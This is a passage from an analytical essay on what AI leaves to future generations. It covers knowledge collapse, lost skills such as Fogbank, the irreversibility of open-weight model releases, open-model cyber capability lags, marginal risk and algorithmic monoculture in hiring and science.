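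None of this evidence covers the next jobs of displaced young workers, so it cannot show whether they have ended up with weaker mentors. Ide can cite only press reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. There is better evidence that a first job matters. Oyer (2006) found that economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research. Emanuel and colleagues (2026) found that young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. A small cut in hiring at the firms with the best mentors could therefore do more harm than a larger cut elsewhere, and total entry-level job numbers would not reveal it.

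### Knowledge that everyone draws on

People also learn from strangers, through textbooks and public forums, who usually get little in return. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI could deplete this shared knowledge.

In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who works hard on a case learns about her patient and also a little about the disease, which other doctors can use. She makes this effort for her patient, without considering the benefit to other doctors. If an AI agent gives her good advice about the patient, she can put in less effort without treating the patient any worse, but she also adds less to what other doctors know.

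General knowledge goes out of date as diseases and treatments change, so people have to keep adding to it. If X is the present stock and c is what everyone's effort adds to it, the stock in the next period is 1/(s + 1/(X + c)), where s is larger when the world changes faster. If s is 0.1 and effort adds 5 in each period, a stock of 5 stays at 5. If AI halves what effort adds to 2.5, the stock falls to about 4.3 after one period and would level off at about 3.9 if effort kept adding 2.5. But the stock will fall further, because the details of a case are less useful to people who understand less about the subject, so they put in even less effort.

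This decline may level off or continue until no general knowledge is left, depending partly on how strongly people's effort responds to rewards. In the model, effort *e* reduces a person's payoff by e^α/α, so a lower α makes effort more responsive. When α is below 1.25, a small stock of knowledge disappears. If effort is responsive enough and the AI accurate enough, knowledge collapses from any starting point. The AI's advice then becomes useless too, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that details of a case are worth nothing without general knowledge.

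A more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a policy that would start with a moratorium on AI agents, to let people rebuild public knowledge, and then permanently cap the accuracy of the agents' advice. Such a cap would give today's patients worse advice for the sake of later ones, which is a lot to ask on the basis of a theoretical model. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always raise welfare and make collapse less likely, so improving them would be a much easier policy to defend.

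The model is open to several objections. In its basic version, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate useful data, knowledge can still fall a long way, but not to zero. They also mention that AI has helped design new proteins. The more such work AI does, the less public knowledge will depend on human effort, though whether knowledge held by machines is a fair substitute is a separate question. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations, in which older people can teach younger ones. She argues that including them would change the conclusions about when knowledge collapses.

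The real-world evidence is suggestive at best. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), an appraisal of the model, cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The decline fits the model, but many of the missing questions may be ones the site had already answered. The appraisal also lists the responsiveness of effort as something researchers still need to measure. Without that measurement, nobody can say whether any real field is near collapse.

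### Recovering a lost skill

A skill is hard to recover after the people who had it have gone. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that even how to build an atomic bomb could be partly forgotten. Designers at American weapons laboratories told them that calculation never settled every question, and that newcomers acquired judgement over years of working with older colleagues and seeing designs tested. Countries that built the bomb later had to work out much for themselves. Britain, whose scientists had taken part in the wartime American project, still needed more than five years to build its own bomb, though it spent much of that time producing the plutonium.

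MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new designers learned the trade, nuclear weapons could in an important sense be uninvented. Later scientists might still build one, since they would have the published physics and know that a bomb was possible, but they would have to reinvent part of the work. Many people would be glad to make this option harder to take up, so the case is more useful for understanding how skills disappear than for deciding which ones to keep.

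The US government had to relearn how to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in some of its nuclear warheads. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making it around 1989. When the government wanted to refurbish the warheads about a decade later, it had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the staff who understood it had retired or left, the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. Engineers followed the surviving records, but the material did not come out right. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a full record of what they knew would have left it out.

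The engineers did succeed, after years of work and tens of millions of dollars. They had old records and a rich government to pay for their failures. A poorer country that had to rebuild its own tax examination or radiology might have neither. But it could hire people from abroad who still had the skill, which nobody could do for Fogbank because the material was secret. Most skills lost to AI will be easier to recover than Fogbank was, as long as countries adopt AI at different speeds.

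The most contested case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia around ten thousand years ago. The archaeologist Rhys Jones argued in the 1970s that Aboriginal Tasmanians later gave up bone tools and fishing. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, suggested that their population was too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most people fall short, but in a large population a few happen to do better, and the next generation copies them. Average skill changes in each generation by −α + β(0.577 + ln N), where N is the number of learners, α is the typical loss in copying and β is how much results vary. If α is seven times β, skill declines when there are fewer than about 616 learners.

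The reasoning resembles Ide's, since in both models a skill improves when many people learn from the few who are best at it. But the Tasmanian evidence may not fit the model. Other researchers think that the islanders stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more food for their effort, and stopped making tools they no longer needed. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen et al., 2016) rejects the general claim that small populations lose complex technology. Europeans also long described Aboriginal Tasmanians as backward, which is a good reason to be careful with a theory that starts from what they lacked. The Tasmanian case is too uncertain to support predictions about AI.

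### Skills that nobody misses

If the Tasmanians gave up fishing because they had better food, they may not have missed it. The same could be true of many skills that people hand over to AI. Few engineers can use a slide rule today, and no one suffers for it. If software reads scans better than a radiologist can, training radiologists to read them unaided may seem as pointless as teaching engineers to use slide rules.

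This objection is right about most skills. Brown Weiss's principle allows substitutes, so successors have no complaint about losing one way of doing something if they have a better one. But the reason people don't miss a skill may be that its substitute hasn't failed yet. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars after satellites made it seem unnecessary, and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. Resuming was easy because the method was in textbooks and other sailors had never stopped using it.

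An engineer can learn to use a slide rule from a book in an afternoon, whereas a radiologist needs years of supervised practice. A hospital would also need radiologists immediately if its software failed, or if it wanted to find out how well the software worked. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers checked it against the records of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A check like this requires some way to tell, without the software, which patients had sepsis.

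A country could keep the option of reading scans without AI by having doctors do so in some hospitals, or on some days of the week, and testing how well they perform. It would also have to make sure that the best of these doctors still had trainees.

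## Why released AI models and published methods cannot be recalled

A developer that keeps a model's weights (its trained parameters) private this year can still publish them next year, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. People may therefore be unable to get rid of a published model even if nearly everyone comes to regret its release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

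On this argument, holding a model back lets successors decide whether to release it, a choice they lose if it is published. But the argument depends on two assumptions that are often wrong: that nobody else will publish something similar, and that the owner of a private model will let successors have it.

### What an owner can withdraw

A model is easiest to withdraw when it runs as a hosted service. Users send their requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can block a user, fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. The developer has no such control over copies of the weights that people have downloaded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), websites that share models can remove one, which stops many casual users, but determined people can still get a copy from someone else.

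AI models are easy to copy because their files are small. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but it can run on just a few.

A developer can also attach a licence that limits how people use a model. Many open-source licences are irrevocable, so the developer can change the terms only for later versions. Even a licence that the developer can cancel will stop only those who worry about being sued. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites this release as evidence that restrictions on who may use a model are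 hard to enforce.

A published method, such as a cheaper way to train models, has no file to delete. A journal can retract the paper, but people who have read it will still know how the method works. Barnett rates continued progress in methods and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but rates losing track of where the chips are as only difficult to reverse.

People who have learned to build models take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. An employer can forbid them to share its secrets but cannot make them forget what they know. Know-how can fade if nobody uses it for long enough, whereas a stored model file does not get worse from disuse.

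Even weights kept private may be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-equipped attackers. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, notes that a country could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it to its rivals. He therefore argues that governments that want to keep the option of restraint should prevent the training of such models, since secrecy afterwards may not be enough.

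### How long withholding lasts

When one company withholds a model, another usually publishes something comparable before long. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months since January. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The lag grew to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the older model. The true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and companies do not always release their best closed models.

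The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in carrying out cyberattacks, which matters more for safety than the lag on a general score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the gap at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and it matched one released almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. The gap was six to ten months in AISI's tests of open models from 2025.

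AISI warned against using these figures to judge other abilities or to predict whether open models will repeat the much larger gains that two closed models made in April 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly worse at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months in October 2026. The two organisations use different tests, so it is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing.

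The lag is a few months because just a few companies, most of them Chinese, choose to publish models that close to the leaders. They could stop, and a withheld ability would then take longer to spread. The delay would depend largely on how fast the cost of training falls.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so reaching a given level of ability takes less computing each year. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* a year, a hundredfold fall takes

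ln 100 / ln *r* years.

If the computing needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, it falls a hundredfold in 4.6 / 1.1, or about 4.2 years. At a factor of six, it takes about 2.6 years. If computing were the whole cost, a model that costs $500 million to train today would then cost $5 million, which a large university could afford.

Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the rate at about three times a year, and says the computing a dollar buys improves by about 1.3 times a year. If both trends hold, the hundredfold fall in cost takes about 3.4 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a slower rate for methods, 2.1 times a year, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct comparison of models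 that reached the same ability with different amounts of computing. The resulting estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, and the researchers considered this approach quite unreliable.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Where the rate comes from | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 6.2 |
| 3 times | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 4.2 |
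| 6 times | Illustration | 2.6 |
| 10 times | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.0 |
| 60 times | Highest estimate cited by Barnett | 1.1 |

These averages may overstate the gains for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the improvement to methods that help more as computing grows. Improvements that help equally at any size account for a factor of only about 2.6, out of a total gain of 3,360 times over roughly a decade. A laboratory with a few dozen chips would therefore benefit much less than a large company. It would also need good data and skilled staff, which do not get cheaper at the same rate.

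Even so, six years is short compared with a generation. Withholding a model usually gains time, perhaps a few months if competitors keep publishing and several years if they do not. AISI describes this lag as a window in which defenders of computer systems can prepare for attacks by open models. Four months may be long enough to update most office computers, but a hospital with old equipment could need years.

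Governments could try to lengthen the delay. Barnett proposes an international ban on training above a set amount of computing, with inspections of large groups of chips to verify compliance. As methods improve, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, so he also proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient. These restrictions might preserve one option for successors, but they would rule out others in the meantime, including some useful research.

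### How release can protect successors

The owner of a private model can also take options away by raising the price, changing how the model behaves, cutting off a whole country or shutting the service down. AISI lists as a benefit of open models that providers cannot change or discontinue them once people are using them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents scientists from repeating experiments that used them. Unlike Cursor, which needs OpenAI's permission to use its models, a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it without the developer's permission.

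Release also affects who decides what a model may do. The developer of a closed model sets one policy for all users, but people can alter an open model to suit their own rules. A community can adapt it to a language that no large company finds profitable, and a clinic can run it without sending patients' records abroad. Tse and colleagues add that openness spreads the ability to study and govern AI beyond a few rich countries and companies.

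For later generations, the strongest reason to publish is that nobody can undo it. Suppose that in 2060 three companies own every capable model, and one of them tells a small country to accept its terms or lose the system its schools run on. If today's developers had published weights good enough to replace that system, the country could refuse, and neither the company nor a hostile government could take the copies away. This is close to Brown Weiss's conservation of access.

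A withheld model can be released later only if somebody keeps the weights and is willing to publish them. Companies go bankrupt and delete old files, and once the weights are gone, future generations can no longer choose to release the model. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company lasts. Weights deposited with a public archive could outlast the company, but the archive would have to guard them against theft.

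Release does not protect everything that future generations might need. A published model stays the same while the world changes. People need chips and engineers to run it, and to rebuild it they would need the training data, which most developers of open-weight models do not release. A developer can also stop publishing its models. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, but when their successor, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, Meta offered it only as a service. Anyone with a copy of Llama can keep using it, but having a copy does not entitle them to later models.

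### What a release adds to existing risks

Whether releasing a model is wise depends partly on its *marginal risk*, the harm that release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If a model only repeats dangerous information that is easy to find on the web, releasing it adds little risk, even if the information looks alarming. Kapoor and colleagues proposed estimating marginal risk separately for each kind of misuse. Researchers would describe the threat, the current harm and the existing defences, then estimate how much risk an open model adds and how easily people could defend against it. They would also state their assumptions.

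Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses against this list and found six incomplete. In their own assessment, they found little added risk from using open models to search for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They found considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. Open models had made these much easier to produce, and good defences were hard to find.

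The conclusion about software flaws dates from early 2024, when models were far weaker. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. This shows that the danger has grown, but working out how much of it comes from release would require knowing what attackers could already do with closed models or without AI.

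Judging models by their marginal risk can also miss risk that builds up over generations, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If every new model adds 5 per cent to the existing risk, no single release looks reckless, but fifteen of them more than double the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation. A government could address it by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the models available in 2024.

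Kapoor and colleagues' method helps identify where each side's argument is strongest, but they did not intend it to settle release decisions, since it leaves out the benefits of openness and unforeseen dangers. When a model adds little to what people can already download, publishing it gives successors a copy that nobody can take away and does little new harm. The case for waiting is much stronger when a model would give many people a serious new way to do harm. The owner can still publish it once defences have improved, and delaying an irreversible decision usually has some value when better information is coming.

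Many models will fall between these cases, because the same ability can help both attackers and defenders. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach in which developers open a model further as they demonstrate its safety. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, the company first let selected security partners test the model, then offered it as a service, and finally published the weights. Until it published the weights, Z.ai could still have withdrawn the model.

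Testers need enough time for this to be useful. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest closed models. If the result had been more worrying, Moonshot would have had at most eleven days to act on it before that date.

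Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This lasts better than training a model to refuse harmful requests, which people with the weights can often undo with a little further training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering the data can resist such tampering ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may remove useful abilities. A user can still supply the missing information when running the model.

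### Technologies that governments have contained

Governments have sometimes reversed the spread of a technology. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out nearly all production of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Relatively few companies made these chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Gas that had already escaped will stay in the atmosphere for decades, but closing factories reduced the chemicals' use because users needed a steady supply of new ones.

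Smallpox was in some ways easier to contain than a released AI model, because hardly anyone wanted the virus. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to two authorised sites, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. But in 2014, staff at a US government research campus found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom. Advances in making DNA also mean that destroying the last samples would no longer rule out the virus's return.

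Encryption software is a closer comparison with model weights. In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, but the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for three years before dropping the case, and had largely relaxed its rules by 2000. The failure to contain strong encryption turned out well, since most people now benefit from it whenever they use a bank's website.

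Model weights are easy to copy and hide, like encryption software, and people want them, unlike smallpox. People who have a copy also don't need fresh supplies from a factory, as users of the banned chemicals did. AI chips are easier to control because a few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones, and most are in large data centres. Controlling chips could therefore limit the training of new models, but it would do much less to limit the use of a published model that runs on a few of them. Kapoor and colleagues noted that some image generators run on a phone, and concluded that stopping their spread was generally not feasible. They still thought it feasible to crack down on versions made specifically to produce abusive images.

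Later generations will have a similar choice with other published models. They cannot return to a world where nobody has the weights, but they can forbid courts to use a model or companies to sell services based on it. Such rules would not stop a criminal with a private copy. They could still keep a town's judges human if the town has somebody qualified to be a judge.

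## Reliance on a few AI models, methods and suppliers

A hospital that no longer trusts its AI system has no real alternative if the other products all make the same mistakes, however many there are. AI is a *monoculture* when many people or institutions rely on the same system, or on systems so similar that they share the same faults. One weakness can then harm all of them at once, as with Brown Weiss's single crop.

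Alternatives can disappear at three levels. Scientists may work with only one kind of method, customers may have only a few suppliers, and the public bodies that test AI may depend on the models they are testing. Variety at one level does not guarantee variety at the others, since ten companies can sell systems built in much the same way.

### When a better algorithm leads to worse choices

Planting a single crop works well until a disease arrives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiter or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in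 random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter may produce any ranking, but each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. For the algorithm, each such pair divides the probability by 2.2. The algorithm therefore ranks the best candidate first 60 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a recruiter.

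| What the firms use | Average value of a firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 62.1 each |
| One uses the algorithm | 64.1 with the algorithm, 61.4 with the recruiter |
| Both use the algorithm | 61.9 each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both buy it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

This is because a second recruiter can correct the first one's mistake. Neither firm hires the best candidate when the algorithm ranks her last, which happens 12.4 per cent of the time. The first recruiter passes her over much more often than that, but the second then judges her afresh and picks her nearly three times in four, so both miss her only 11.6 per cent of the time.

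The loss here is tiny, but Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example where it is about 4 per cent. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, the firms gain by sharing it. The result also depends on the kind of errors people make. With errors like those above, there is always some algorithm that produces this effect, however good the recruiters are. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

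Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put an upper limit on what is lost when each firm chooses its own source of hiring advice. The best overall assignment of the available sources to firms would produce hires worth, on average, at most twice as much as those resulting from the firms' own choices of source. This holds for any number of firms, provided every source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly.

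Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) answer the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out of every job. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They add that a vendor could combine many separate assessments into one ranking, which did better in their simulations than having firms judge separately. But collecting those assessments might cost so much that there would be little point in having the algorithm.

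Hedden and Raghavan are more concerned that people will stop trying alternatives. Suppose everyone chooses between two treatments by looking at one shared record of results. If the better treatment happens to do badly early on, everyone abandons it, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all give up on it. They prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely to leave society wrong about which option is better. A little deliberate experimentation can prevent this, and most large online platforms already do some.

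Leaving alternatives untested matters more to later generations than a slightly worse hire does. A firm can hire someone better next time, but later generations will have no good reason to trust an alternative that nobody has tested.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Firms could avoid sharing an algorithm by using models from different companies, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In the other, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate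 models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would probably mislead people too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for this in a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with several Claude models. It found signs of shared errors, but one of the results was based on only 12 questions and could have been due to chance.

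Asking several models and taking the majority answer is less useful when the models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often did not select the correct answer. This may be partly because weaker models outvoted the best one.

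*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Any two sensible forecasters who both give an event a 70 per cent chance will be wrong in the same direction if it doesn't happen, so without a comparable figure for human forecasters, the correlations are little evidence of a problem particular to AI.

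Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, fewer than 1 per cent would have got none. Some agreement between models is reasonable, since good judges should often agree on who is unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model underrates has less chance of a different result from another than the number of models suggests.

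When a question has no single right answer, AI models may all offer the same few ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the highest score. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

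These scores are hard to interpret because the study did not collect human answers to the same requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to the same request often score as similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this effect does not explain all of the similarity.

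Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request for a metaphor with 15 newer models. Of the 12 topics they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers, and 80.5 per cent of them mentioned a river. The models also produced many rarer metaphors, and their answers varied more when the researchers changed the instructions. Users can therefore get other ideas by asking for them, though many will accept the first answer.

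People's own work seems to become only a little more alike when they use AI. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites an analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer that combined 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant effect.

A second supplier still helps a public service if the first raises its price or withdraws its model. It protects less against errors, so the service should test both systems on the same difficult cases before using one to check the other.

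### How chips favour some research ideas

Models may resemble one another because researchers have settled on similar methods. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. She gave neural networks, the method behind today's leading AI, as an example of a good idea delayed in this way.

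By 1989 researchers had most of the techniques they needed for deep neural networks, which learn through many layers of simple calculations. But ordinary processors were bad at doing many such calculations at once, and the popular programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were better suited to rival systems based on logical rules. In the 2000s researchers began to use graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and films, and found that they suited neural networks very well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for an experiment in recognising cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

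Companies now design chips specifically for neural networks, which makes it harder for other ideas to compete. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a different design for recognising images that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. According to figures she cites, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so nobody was likely to make one for an unproven idea. Arthur's increasing returns apply here too, because chips improve for whichever method is already popular.

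Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks may not have been good enough. Neural networks did eventually succeed, so the hardware lottery delayed researchers by a few decades without destroying the option. They were lucky that sales to video game players had already funded the chips they needed.

Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, makes a similar but broader claim about science. Reviewers judge new work by the standards of existing methods, doctoral students spend years learning those methods, and funders prefer projects that look feasible. Mabrok concludes that much better theories probably exist but differ too much from current ones to be reached through small improvements. The account of incentives is plausible, but the conclusion is very hard to test because nobody can compare current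 theories with ones that haven't been developed.

Investors have put large sums into alternatives to large language models. World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional spaces, raised about $1 billion in early 2026. So did AMI Labs, which Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun founded to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. In late 2025, Unconventional AI raised $475 million to design a new kind of energy-saving computer. For comparison, OpenAI announced a single funding round of $40 billion in March 2025.

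Inception raised $50 million in November 2025 for text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage at once and then refines it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) had warned that developers might neglect text diffusion because chip makers were designing for transformers, the standard kind of language model. But Inception's models run on ordinary Nvidia chips, so existing hardware has not prevented the use of this method. Companies building models of the physical world also use neural networks and similar chips, so they widen the range of methods less than their funding suggests. Unconventional AI comes closer to addressing Hooker's concern.

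Private money may also run out too soon. Hooker notes that hardware made from new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop, while venture capital funds usually must repay their investors in about 10. She therefore recommends sustained funding from governments and companies.

### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Scientists in other fields may also change what they study because of AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They used a language model to map the papers, with similar ones close together, and measured how much of the map a sample of papers covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63 per cent less of the map than other papers, most likely because AI works best where there is already a lot of data. Scientists who used AI published about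 three times as many papers as those who did not, which gives others a strong reason to use it too.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that, in most fields, the five most common topics accounted for a larger share of AI papers than of other papers, by about 20 percentage points. It compared AI with other methods and found this clustering only with AI, although papers that share any tool might be expected to cluster around the problems it suits. Only 0.75 per cent of the papers used AI, so the finding does not show that science as a whole has become narrower.

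Most of Hao and colleagues' evidence comes from before chatbots, and newer studies disagree about what has happened since. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found no change in the variety of topics in physics and mathematics after 2022. Variety fell in health and life sciences, and fell faster after 2022, but much of the similarity between papers came from their format. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists, especially those later in their careers, worked across a wider range of fields once language models became common, but it could not show that the models were the cause.

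Science as a whole can cover fewer topics even when individual scientists explore more of them. If a chemist and a geologist take up the same popular problem in biology, each has a broader career than before, but a problem in each of their old fields may lose a researcher.

The risk could grow if AI systems choose which problems to research. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas using five language models and five systems for automating research. The ideas were more alike than human papers in the same area and stayed closer to the papers the systems had started from. More capable AI might not have this problem. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to make small additions to what they know, while very capable AI encourages them to explore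 further.

### What successors could inherit and what it would cost

Archived model weights are the cheapest thing to pass on. Storing one of the largest open models costs a few hundred dollars a year at ordinary cloud prices. An archive would have to spend much more on guarding private weights and on keeping software and chips that can still run the archived models. Future generations could then check an old result or go back to a system that worked better for them.

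Public computing facilities cost far more. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025 with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. In 2023 a US government task force put the cost of a national AI research facility at $2.6 billion over six years. Such facilities let universities study AI without a company's permission, but governments have to replace the chips every few years. If they always buy the same kind of chip as everyone else, the facilities will not support research that needs different hardware. Governments could reserve a small part of the budget for unusual machines.

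Weather forecasting shows why it can be worth maintaining a method that does not use AI. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model every day alongside its older model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. The AI model uses about a thousand times less energy to make a forecast, so keeping the older one is expensive. But the AI model was trained on records of past weather that scientists had reconstructed with a physics-based model. It also still relies on the older system for an estimate of current conditions, so closing that system to save money would take away data the AI model needs.

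Independent laboratories and evaluators mainly need skilled staff, and AI companies can usually pay those people more. The British government provided £100 million in 2023 to start what became AISI. Evaluators also need methods of their own. Many researchers save money by having one AI model grade another's answers, but Kim and colleagues found that the grader tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. It was especially likely to accept wrong answers from models made by the same company. Evaluators therefore have to pay for some questions with answers that people have checked.

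### Variety without more frontier developers

Encouraging more organisations to develop AI could be dangerous. If each leading developer had a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of the others, five developers would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one accident that year. With twenty, the chance would be about 33 per cent. Having more competitors would also make it harder to agree on a pause, and each developer might take more risks for fear of falling behind.

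This is a good objection to having more companies build the most capable models, but a much weaker objection to having a variety of methods. Twenty companies training similar models on similar data would add a lot of risk and little variety. A few such companies could instead coexist with many groups studying weaker systems built in other ways. For example, a weather centre can maintain its physics-based model without developing the most capable AI models.

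Keeping the frontier small would make customers depend more heavily on a few companies, so rules on notice and switching would matter more. Regulators would have fewer companies to inspect, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm. But if regulators missed a fault, it would affect far more people.

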